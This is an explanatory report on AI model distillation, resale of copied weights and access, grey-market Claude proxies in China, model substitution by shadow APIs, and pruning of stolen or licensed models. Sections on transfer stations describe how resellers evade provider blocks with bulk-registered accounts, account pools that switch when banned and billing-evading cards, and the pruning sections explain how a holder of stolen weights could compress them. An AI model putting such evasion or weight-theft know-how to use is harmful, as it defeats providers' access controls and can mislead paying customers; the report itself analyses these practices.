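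Better security does little about copiers who never deceive the provider. Variant describes customers with valid accounts selling records of their conversations, which a distiller could buy without dealing with Larkmoor. Another company could distil a published student model and gain some of Lark's abilities indirectly. Both copiers would keep their gains under an access-based rule. Sokhansanj accepts such distillation so long as it is safe and lawful, because it helps prevent the few companies with the most computing power and user data from controlling AI development.

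## The case that learning from rival models is ordinary practice

Sokhansanj and Lambert defend distillation but would still punish a company that lied to get access. Others think the American developers have little to complain about. They argue that AI companies routinely train on one another's outputs, and that these developers built their own models from other people's books, songs and web pages. The Chinese government holds this view most firmly. Lambert and other builders of open models share much of it because they use distillation themselves. The argument covers only distillation, not resold or pruned copies.

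### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce formally responded on 27 July 2026 to Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, the ministry said such accusations had no factual or legal basis. It added that Chinese models come out very soon after the leading American ones, and that some already lead in certain abilities.

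Neither fact rules out distillation. A developer can add distilled data late, during fine-tuning, and can switch to a new teacher as fast as MiniMax allegedly did. A student model can also overtake its teacher. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs*, Lambert recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and credits much of that to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

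The dates help Moonshot more against the specific charge about Fable. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert judged from the timeline that Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher on Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2. That contradicts Kratsios, but it does not rule out that Moonshot used older models, and the US agencies listed seventeen others.

The Chinese government gave a fuller defence on 9 September, the day after the agencies' advisory. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), called distillation "inherently a neutral technical method" that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry said it helps models learn efficiently and brings AI to developing countries. It accused the US of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' commercial interests and a monopoly on computing power,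 and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, Mao asked the US to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the July statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), and noted that the ministry flatly denied distillation by Chinese companies while arguing that it was widespread in both countries. The two claims are compatible, since a practice can be harmless even if a particular company has not engaged in it. But a general defence of distillation does not answer an accusation about 24,000 false accounts. The ministry came closest to addressing the accounts when it complained that some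 American companies impose unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions. If Anthropic had no right to refuse Chinese customers, using a proxy service to gain access would look more like avoiding an unfair rule than committing fraud. However, sellers in most industries can choose which countries to serve, and the ministry did not explain why AI should be different.

The six companies have said very little. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) found no official statement from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax just after Anthropic accused them in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters (2026) asked about Anthropic's June letter. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry had not rebutted the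 specific claims in the September advisory, and that none of the six companies was publicly known to have done so.

Moonshot's silence is weak evidence, because a company facing possible sanctions may prefer to let its government respond. The state-run Global Times complained that the advisory provided no evidence (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Moonshot would find a detailed rebuttal harder without the agencies' records, but it could still say whether its staff had used Claude.

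### How common distillation is

The best-known admission came from an American, Elon Musk, on 30 April 2026, when he was testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from its non-profit origins. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's AI company, xAI, had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered, "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies." Pressed on whether that was a yes, he said, "Partly." Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called it perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far.

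Musk also told the court that using other AIs to "validate" one's own was standard practice, according to TechRound, which cited Reuters. Validation could mean only checking a model's answers against another's, rather than training on them, and Musk did not say how much xAI had done of either. His testimony is good evidence about xAI, since he had nothing to gain by admitting it, but weaker evidence about other companies, because calling the practice standard makes his admission sound better. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and the outcome did not depend on whether distillation was lawful.

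In Interconnects, Lambert writes that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. Lambert's evidence includes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models, which are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models that Lambert helped build at Ai2, which learned from a mix of open and closed ones. Outsiders can check Nvidia's models because it is one of the few developers to publish the data it uses after the main training run. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early data for this stage of training its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026).

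The Commerce Ministry is therefore right that American companies distil Chinese models. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 for others to use, and the ministry presents Chinese open models as a resource for companies worldwide, including American ones. Anthropic made no such offer to Moonshot. xAI is a better comparison because it distilled a competitor's closed model, yet the September advisory named only Chinese companies. The advisory's stated subject was campaigns from China, and Musk's testimony did not address false accounts, but a government that considered distillation itself theft would have had reason to look at xAI too.

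Providers also let the practice grow. Lambert recalls that academics and builders of open models worried in 2022 and 2023 about the terms forbidding it, but stopped worrying during 2024 because nobody had acted against the smaller developers. Lambert knows of only one prominent case before those of the Chinese companies in which a provider restricted a corporate customer's accounts. A small developer could reasonably have concluded that providers did not mind, but a company whose accounts Anthropic kept closing could not.

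### The charge of a double standard

Critics outside China make a different charge of hypocrisy, over copyright. Fortune's headline on Anthropic's February accusations included the phrase "How the turn tables" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). In September 2025 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over more than seven million pirated books. Computer Weekly listed other disputes, including a $3 billion claim by music publishers over more than 20,000 songs and twelve copyright cases against OpenAI. In August 2026 units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued Anthropic, alleging one of the "most blatant ongoing thefts of intellectual property in history" (Berkowitz (2026), in *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property*).

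Anthropic defended its training methods to the US Copyright Office in 2023 by saying that it used copyrighted works to analyse statistical relationships between words and concepts, which had nothing to do with the works' expressive purpose. Against the music publishers, it argued that it could not assemble enough text by negotiating licences "at any price". A Chinese developer could make almost the same arguments, since it too analyses statistical patterns in text and cannot buy a licence from Anthropic. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct materially differed from their own use of other people's work, and had received no reply by publication.

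Training on books and distilling a rival's model differ in ways that do not all favour the developers. An author whose book ends up in a training set wrote every sentence of it, and copyright protects those sentences. A distiller collects text that Claude generated, in which Anthropic probably has no copyright, so in that respect the AI companies took more. But one novel is a minute part of what Claude learned from, whereas a student model may get much of a skill from a single teacher model. Lambert estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges with Claude together came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. A comparable set of training examples for Ai2's Olmo 3 had 20 billion.

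Consent is a stronger point for the developers. Most writers were never asked, whereas Anthropic said no in its terms and again each time it closed an account. Anthropic's argument about licences also depends on there being too many rights holders to negotiate with, since they include everyone who has put text on the web. Moonshot needed permission from one company, which had refused it. But Anthropic's argument is weaker against the music publishers, because a few large companies control tens of thousands of songs and are used to selling licences. And although nobody asked the people who wrote the seven million pirated books, that does not mean they agreed to the piracy.

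The developers' strongest argument is about competition. Anthropic told the Copyright Office that its training "does not prevent the sale of the original works". A distilled model, however, can compete with its teacher by doing the same job for less. Fortune reports that Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and Fable costs $50, and someone who needs code written may well treat them as substitutes. Few people would ask Claude for a summary instead of buying a novel they wanted to read, although a songwriter might reply that Claude can write competing lyrics.

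The comparison therefore seriously weakens Google's broad claim that reproducing a model's abilities through its API is theft even when access is legitimate. If building a product from what others paid to create, without their permission, is theft, then Google's own training is hard to defend. The comparison is a much weaker defence for a company that used thousands of false names. Anthropic paid to settle a claim about pirated books while maintaining that training on copyrighted work is lawful. Sokhansanj and Lambert make a similar distinction between using false accounts and distillation itself.

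None of this makes the distillers' conduct right. A novelist can consistently regard both kinds of training as theft and complain about both Anthropic and Moonshot.

### Imitation and competition

People who defend distillation as ordinary competition also argue that it prevents a handful of companies from owning AI. Developers with the most computing power can try more ideas and generate more training data. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Lambert describes distillation as "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". Ai2 needed millions of hours of chip time to generate data for Olmo 3, and got it from a national supercomputer and donated cloud credits. A group without such help can buy answers from an API as needed instead of committing to its own cluster.

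Sokhansanj adds that the leading developers benefited from open-source software, published research and their users' data. If they can learn from everyone else and stop others from learning from them, they will pull further ahead. Kratsios accepted part of this argument when he called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing small open models.

Customers gain as well. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek charges $0.87 for V4, by Fortune's figures, though distillation is only one possible reason for the low prices. Chen and Li reported that four of the five most-used models on OpenRouter in the first week of September were Chinese. American companies also build on these models. The coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and the Commerce Ministry pointed out that nearly 200 US start-ups had urged their government not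 to cut off access to Chinese open models. Lambert fears that rules against distillation could create legal risk for anyone who uses such models. American academics and small companies would then lose their main source of open models, and replacing it would take at least six months.

Model owners reply that imitation is healthy only if the inventor has time to earn something first. A carmaker that copies a rival's engine has to take it apart, work out how to manufacture it and build a production line, while the rival is selling cars. Distillation shortens that head start, so a developer has less reason to build the next model.

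A developer might also sell less access to its current model. Lambert acknowledges that a developer worried enough about distillation could offer its best models only through its own apps, but doubts that any leading company will give up its API soon. Google has already taken a milder step by hiding Gemini's reasoning traces, which it used to show users. Lambert thinks it probably did so for fear of distillation. Prominent early research on reasoning models had built on Gemini. In that case, researchers bore some of the harm from unrestricted copying, though they are among the people supposed to benefit under the competition argument.

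How much the head start shrinks depends on how much work distillation saves. Lambert thinks it saves less than it used to. Collecting a teacher's answers is only the start of a long process, and reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of a model's final ability, requires the student to make its own attempts at each task. If Lambert is right, owners lose less than they claim and small developers gain less, which weakens both the complaint about lost incentives and the competition argument. Specialised tools are an exception, because their developers can gain much more than the model owners lose. For example, a research group that builds a PDF converter with GPT's help saves a great deal of labour and takes hardly any business from OpenAI.

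Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital, whom Lambert quotes, suggests that distillation may even benefit the leading American companies. Rivals that rely on it to stay close behind might never learn the techniques they would need to overtake them, and cutting those rivals off could force them to learn. People have long had the same dispute about export controls on chips. Lambert's reading of the Chinese companies' published research gives reason to doubt Xu's argument, because it shows that they already have excellent systems for reinforcement learning.

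## Resale of copied models and of access to them

Resale, which even people who defend distillation rarely defend, covers three different businesses. Some sellers take a file of weights and offer it as their own model. Others sell access to a closed model that stays on its owner's servers. Others sell transcripts of a model's answers, which developers buy as training data.

### Putting a new name on someone else's weights

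A published model is a folder of files. The largest contain the weights, and smaller ones describe the layers, list the tokens and supply the code that loads the model. The model's name isn't used in its calculations, so someone who copies the model can replace the name throughout the files in a few minutes without changing the answers.

Light fine-tuning disguises the copy a little better. A few hundred examples in which the model introduces itself by its new name will usually teach it to use that name, which takes perhaps an hour or two on a rented chip for a small model. Merging the copy with another model needs no training. Two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor have weights in matching positions, so a program can average each pair. For example, 0.30 and 0.34 become 0.32. The merged model answers slightly differently from both parents.

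If the weights came from an open release, the licence determines what a reseller may do. Under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which many open-weight developers use, anyone may rename a model, change it and sell it, provided they pass on the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed. Some developers add their own terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3 required anyone distributing a derived model to begin its name with "Llama 3" and to display "Built with Meta Llama 3".

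On 29 May 2024 three students announced Llama3-V as a model that could interpret images as well as text. They said it could be trained for $500 and outperformed GPT-4V, Gemini Ultra and Claude Opus, according to Java Tech Enthusiast's *Did Stanford’s Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?* Users soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), the code was much the same apart from some renamed variables. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also matched, down to special symbols that ModelBest had introduced. A user called pzc163 posted a comparison of the code on MiniCPM's page and accused the Llama3-V team of stealing the project's academic work.

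Matching code shows only that someone copied code. Better evidence that the students had copied the weights came from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, ancient Chinese texts from the Warring States period. ModelBest's researchers had spent months scanning and labelling characters from the slips and had never published that data. On 2 June ModelBest reported that Llama3-V could read the characters too, and made the same mistakes as ModelBest's own model. Copying the code would not have given the students' model that ability, whereas copying the weights would explain the ability, the mistakes and how a team could build such a model for $500.

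Two of the three, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg of Stanford, admitted that "our architecture is very similar" (South China Morning Post, *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*). They apologised to MiniCPM's authors for not checking properly (Caixin Global, *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model*, 2024). Sharma said the third member, Mustafa Aljadery of the University of Southern California, had written the code and had not responded when the other two asked for the training code and proof of originality (Yicai Global, *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*). Admitting to a similar architecture is not admitting to copying the weights, so that part of the case depends on ModelBest's test.

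The students could have reused ModelBest's code openly by keeping the notices, including the licence and marking their changes, since Ecosyste.ms lists a later copy of the repository under Apache 2.0. The weights had a separate licence. The project's pages disappeared, and the dispute seems to have ended with the apology. Li Dahai, ModelBest's chief executive, told a Beijing conference on 14 June that the affair showed the need for open-source development (Global Times' *Chinese CEO responds following plagiarism by Stanford AI team* (2024)).

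### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The coding start-up Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without saying that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a user found a model identifier that revealed this. Yulun Du, who leads Moonshot's tokenizer team, reported the next day that Composer 2's tokenizer was identical to Kimi's and publicly asked Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell about the licence and payment (besthub.dev's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*). A matching tokenizer alone is weak evidence of copied weights, because a developer can reuse a tokenizer and train new weights.

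Cursor confirmed the same day that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*). If so, Composer 2 was far more than a renamed copy of the Kimi model. But the share of computing measures Cursor's effort, and a model can change a great deal in training and still be derived from someone else's weights.

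Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence that required any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Besthub.dev argued that Cursor must have passed the threshold because investors valued it at $29.3 billion. Valuation is not revenue, but a company valued that highly very probably had enough revenue to pass the threshold.

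Cursor replied that it had complied through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models for others. Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership, within about a day of Du's challenge by besthub.dev's timeline. A developer can grant a customer different terms from those it offers the public, so leaving out Kimi's name may not have breached anything, depending on what the agreement with Fireworks allowed. Cursor evidently kept the relationship going, because its next model, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5 (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*).

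Cursor had Moonshot's permission to use its model, but Cursor's customers had no way of knowing at launch that the base model was Chinese. Some American companies would want to know that before sending their code to the model.

Both Moonshot and ModelBest had published their weights. Leaks of closed weights are rarer, and the clearest example involves the French developer Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. His public response was mild, and he suggested that the uploader might consider attribution. By then hobbyists were fine-tuning Miqu and merging it with other models.

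### Selling access through transfer stations

Most resellers of closed models sell access without ever having the weights. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and developers there cannot reach OpenAI's API directly either, so many use grey-market proxies known as transfer stations. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) explains that a programmer only has to change the address to which a coding tool sends its requests and pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The station forwards each request from one of its own accounts and returns the answer. Anthropic sees the station's internet address, not the programmer's.

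Resellers in China operate fairly openly. An occupant of a Beijing office building told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other American models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). The most popular Claude listings on the shopping site Taobao showed 50,000 transactions, according to a report quoted in ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

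Many of these stations rely on suppliers. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes merchants who sell bulk-registered accounts, as well as virtual payment cards designed to pass American and European billing checks. Other operators combine dozens or hundreds of accounts into a pool, with software that spreads requests across them and switches accounts when the provider blocks one. The transfer station buys from the pool and adds a Chinese-language website, billing and customer support. Some operators run both the pool and the station.

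Nearly every station Lenhard examined used one of two free programs, one-api or new-api. A company can legitimately use the same software to share its own accounts among staff, so finding it on a server does not prove that the operator is reselling anything.

Prices are very low. Qian reports that a dollar's worth of tokens usually sells for one yuan, about 14 US cents. Lenhard found one package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about two cents per dollar of credit.

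The stations can charge so little because many of them pay well below list price, or nothing. Some register accounts in bulk to collect free trial credit. Others exploit Anthropic's $200-a-month subscription, which allows far more use than $200 would buy at the API's price per token. Wallstreetcn's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利* describes stations dividing one subscription among 20 customers, which brings the cost to $10 a month per customer. Employees of large technology companies who have cheap or unlimited access have connected their own keys to private stations, and some operators use stolen cards. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from those cards. Some stations buy wholesale from authorised distributors, so a low price is not in itself evidence of fraud.

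Competition has made the business less attractive. A Chinese-language Wallstreetcn article describes price wars and small operators closing, some disappearing with customers' deposits. It also reports that Chinese police detained several station owners.

### Whether customers get the model they paid for

A customer of a transfer station cannot see where a request goes, so the station can sell access to Claude Opus, Anthropic's expensive model, and use a cheaper one instead.

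Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied services they call shadow APIs, which they found by searching the code behind academic papers. They identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed venues. They then tested eight models on each of three services by sending a standard set of questions and comparing the answers with a database of known models' typical responses.

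In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers looked more like those of a different model than the one advertised. Two services selling GPT-5 returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model that is cheap to run. One selling GPT-4o mini seemed to be using a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. In tests on services that Zhang and colleagues set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged an honest service only 3% of the time.

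The 46% figure overstates how often customers got something worse. In four of the eleven cases, the apparent substitute was a newer or larger model from the same family as the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. Closely related models may have been mistaken for each other, or sellers may have used whatever their accounts offered. In another case, the substitute was an earlier version of the same DeepSeek model. That leaves six clear downgrades, a quarter of the combinations tested.

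The study's most quoted result is that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a medical exam through the official API and about 37% through each of the three shadow services. Qian cites this as evidence of model swapping, but the fingerprint test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three. Each service also matched the official answers on nearly the same share of questions (49.57% to 49.65%), which suggests a shared cause such as a common supplier or a changed setting. Zhang and colleagues caution that the cause cannot be determined from poor scores alone.

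Customers may not notice that the model has been swapped. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model scored 43% and the real GPT-4o mini scored 45%. The gap was clear only in competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3% and GPT-4o mini scored 14%. A researcher who unknowingly used the Qwen model would publish its results as GPT-4o mini's.

### Selling transcripts

A transfer station can keep a copy of everything that passes through it. A coding session might include the programmer's request, the model's attempts, the errors that came back and the version that finally worked. This record is useful training data because it contains a real problem and evidence of which solution worked. It also costs the station little, because customers have already paid for the answers, and the station can sell the same transcript to several buyers. Qian reports that some Chinese developers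 consider the logs the station's real source of profit and the cheap tokens a way to attract customers.

It is unclear how often stations sell their logs, and Qian could not verify that they do so systematically. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no stated origin circulate on Hugging Face, but the people who compiled them could have gathered them directly from Claude. An anonymous poster on a forum that Lenhard studied described distillation as an industry worth billions of yuan, but that post alone is weak evidence.

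In a report of 10 September 2026 on seven Chinese developers, Anthropic alleged that developers had bought users' transcripts from third-party resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic said some had also fed their own users' conversations into Claude, or silently passed customers' requests to it. Those customers would have received Claude's answers while thinking they were using a Chinese model, and the developer would have kept both the questions and the answers. China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the alleged routing of sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The regulator is apparently concerned about Chinese users' privacy rather than Anthropic's losses.

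Reuters examined the demand for such data by reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents. It found that Chinese companies have developed software to automate the collection of American models' answers and employ specialists to prepare them for training (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

Some of the researchers described their methods openly. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. The team then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write non-Chinese examples, then improved and graded the examples and trained smaller Qwen models on them. A former Alibaba engineer said the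 method is appealing because a team pays once for an expensive answer and can train on it repeatedly.

These examples show that Chinese developers use American models' answers as raw material, but they do not show that the teams bought those answers from a transfer station. The researchers published their methods, which people running a secret operation would be unlikely to do. Government documents encouraged distillation in general without telling companies to distil American models.

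### What the owner can see

Owners have the best chance of catching a renamed model when the seller publishes it for download, because they can compare the files directly. Users spotted Llama3-V within days. If the seller keeps the weights on its own servers, as Cursor did, the owner has to query the model from outside and hope for a slip like the exposed identifier. The seller may also deny the claim, as Huawei did in 2025 when researchers claimed that its Pangu model came from Alibaba's Qwen.

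Resold access passes through the owner's servers, so the owner can see the traffic but not who is sending it. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest looking for subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price, and for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use. An owner could also buy access from a transfer station, send a distinctive question through it and see which account delivers the question. This would expose only one account in a large pool, or none if the station had substituted another model. An exposed account could also be carrying both a student's homework and a distiller's requests.

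Transcript sales are the hardest to detect. When a programmer in Shanghai asks Claude to fix a bug, the request is ordinary work, so it doesn't look suspicious. The station later sells the record from its own server, and the buyer never contacts Anthropic. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that providers may stop direct collection but still miss purchases of other people's conversations. A developer that bought transcripts would also have gained more from Claude than the number of exchanges through its own accounts would suggest.

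## Pruning a stolen or licensed model into a smaller one

Pruning a model requires its weights, whereas a developer can buy transcripts of a model's output without having the model. A customer who uses Claude through an API therefore cannot prune it. Anyone can prune an open-weight model they have downloaded, and a firm that had bought stolen weights could prune that model too.

The usual reason to prune is the cost of memory. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token, but the chips must hold all of them because the next token may need different ones. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, whose experts hold 116 billion of its 122 billion parameters and take up about 240 gigabytes. Deleting half of the experts would shrink the model to about 125 gigabytes.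 A firm with the stolen weights of the invented model Lark could use the freed memory to serve more customers at once.

### Scoring, deleting and retraining

Pruning a model usually means scoring its parts by how much they contribute, deleting the lowest-scoring parts, and briefly training what remains so that it adjusts to the deletions. The simplest score for a single weight is its size. If a unit in the network multiplies the inputs 3 and 2 by the weights 0.8 and 0.01 and adds the results, it outputs 2.42. Without the second weight, it outputs 2.40.

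Deleting individual weights can shrink a network to a small fraction of its weights with little loss of accuracy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *You are caught stealing my winning lottery ticket!*, cut an image-recognition network to 1.2% of its weights over 27 rounds of pruning. It still labelled 93.60% of test images correctly, compared with 93.67% for the full network. But this kind of pruning leaves zeros scattered through the network's tables of numbers, so the file shrinks only if special software stores just the surviving numbers and their positions. Ordinary chips also take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number.

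Deleting whole layers or experts is cruder than deleting individual weights, because each layer or expert contains some useful weights. But the resulting model is smaller and immediately needs less memory on ordinary hardware.

### Pruning with permission

Researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia prune large models to get small ones with less compute than training them from scratch. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how they pruned Nemotron-4 15B, which Nvidia owned and could prune without anyone's permission. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to two models that other companies had released openly, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's NeMo 12B.

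Researchers cut a Llama model to about 4.5 billion parameters in two ways. They made a shallower version by removing 16 consecutive layers out of 32, and a narrower version by keeping every layer but reducing the numbers each one passed on per token from 4,096 to 3,072. After retraining, the narrower version solved 41.2% of grade-school maths problems in a test and the shallower one 16.8%, compared with 48.6% for the original. The gap between the two versions was much smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the narrower one scored 60.5%, the shallower one 58.7% and the original 65.3%.

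Sreenivas and colleagues retrained each pruned model by distillation, with the unpruned model as the teacher. Because they had the teacher's weights, they could train the pruned model on all of the teacher's output probabilities, not just its text. Meta and Mistral had kept their training data private, and the original models were poor teachers on Nvidia's data, so the team first trained each teacher on about 100 billion tokens of that data. Someone who stole a model's weights without its training data could use the same method, so keeping the data secret does not prevent pruning.

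The pruned Mistral model needed 380 billion tokens of retraining, about a fortieth of the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B. The two models are similar in size, and the pruned one scored higher on all nine tests. The comparison leaves out whatever Mistral spent on training the parent model, an expense that someone who copied the parent without paying for it would also avoid.

Nvidia published the pruned weights under a permissive licence, and the names of the Llama versions begin with "Llama", as Meta's licences require. A thief could follow the same technical steps without the owner's permission.

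### Pruning a model's experts

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B, which has 32 layers with eight experts in each. A small component called the router scores the experts for every token and picks the top two. It converts their scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses these to combine the two outputs.

In *Exploiting the Experts*, Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and colleagues (2025) used Mixtral to study what they call unauthorised compression. They assume an adversary who has the weights and wants a smaller model for one task. After a logging step, the adversary prunes the model and realigns it.

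Logging means running examples of the task through the model and recording the share of each token that the router gives to each expert. An expert's attribution score is its part of the total:

A(i) = Σₜ g(t, i) ÷ Σⱼ Σₜ g(t, j)

Here g(t, i) is expert i's share of token t, and the denominator adds up the shares of all experts over all tokens. Suppose a layer processes three tokens, and expert 1 gets 0.7 of the first, 0.6 of the second and 0.5 of the third. Its score is 1.8 out of 3, or 60%. Expert 2 gets 0.3 of the first token and 0.5 of the third, so it scores 27%. Expert 3 gets 0.4 of the second, so it scores 13%. The other five experts score zero.

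The adversary then prunes the experts, keeping either a fixed number with the highest scores or every expert above a threshold. If only experts 1 and 2 remain in this layer, the router must give expert 3's share of the second token to expert 2. Realigning means fine-tuning the remaining experts on a small set of labelled examples. The adversary can use fewer labels by choosing the examples on which the pruned model is least certain, a technique called active learning.

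Guha Neogi and colleagues measured the results on three tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes judging whether a film review is favourable. The table below gives their accuracy figures for Mixtral 8x7B before any realignment. The parameter counts are calculated from the dimensions that Jiang and colleagues published. Each expert in a layer has about 176 million weights, so one expert per layer comes to 5.6 billion across all 32 layers. The rest of the model has about 1.6 billion. The counts assume that the pruner deletes the same number of experts from every layer, which Guha Neogi and colleagues do not specify.

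| Experts kept per layer | Parameters left | Share of the original | GLUE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (whole model) | 46.7 billion | 100% | 86.1% |
| 4 | 24.2 billion | 52% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 12.9 billion | 28% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 7.2 billion | 16% | 71.4% |

Guha Neogi and colleagues point out that a model with two experts keeps more than 90% of the original's accuracy. This understates the loss, because errors rise from about 14 in 100 to 21, and guessing would score about 44% if the three tasks count equally. The model with two experts keeps 83% of the original's advantage over guessing, and the model with one expert keeps 65%.

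Realigning recovered much of the loss. The two-expert model rose from 78.9% to 82.1% with 10,000 randomly chosen examples, and to 83.9% with 6,000 chosen by active learning. On XSum, a news summarisation test, a score for overlap with a reference summary fell from 36.7 to 30.9 after pruning and recovered to 34.8 with 12,000 examples. Guha Neogi and colleagues did not fine-tune the whole model on the same examples, so some of the gain may come from training on the task, and the pruned model may be further behind the whole model than these scores suggest.

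### How far to trust the figures

All three of the study's test sets date from the 2010s, and GLUE only requires choosing between a few answers. Other work on the same model suggests that pruning harms writing much more. In *REAP the Experts* (2025), Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues deleted half of Mixtral 8x7B's experts using a better scoring method, without retraining. The model's average fell from 73.6% to 67.3% on multiple-choice tests, but from 29.6% to 16.5% on writing code, so a copier who wanted a coding assistant would have lost nearly half of the original's score.

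The text-prediction results, from a set of Wikipedia articles, are hard to interpret. Guha Neogi and colleagues report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, and they state that lower is better. On their scale the whole model scores 100, the four-expert version 88.7, the two-expert version 79.4 and the one-expert version 65.3. Taken literally, Mixtral predicted text better the more experts they deleted. They suggest that pruning may have removed harmful experts, but the same deletions lowered the model's GLUE score by almost 15 points.

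The figures would make sense as a measure of retained ability, with higher scores better, except that fine-tuning to repair the two-expert version then lowered its score from 79.4 to 71.0. One of the two tables must be wrong or mislabelled, and the perplexity results are best ignored.

Guha Neogi and colleagues did not compare their attribution score with deleting experts at random, reasoning that an informed choice must do better. It probably does on Mixtral, but on newer models the choice of score matters a great deal.

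### Newer models and better scores

Mixtral has a few large experts, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 384 small ones in each layer and uses eight for each token. Lasby, working at the chip company Cerebras, and colleagues deleted half of Kimi K2's experts without retraining the model. They compared several ways of choosing which to delete, including counting how often the router picked each expert. Their own method, REAP, scores an expert by multiplying its share of each token it handled by the size of its output for that token, then averaging the results.

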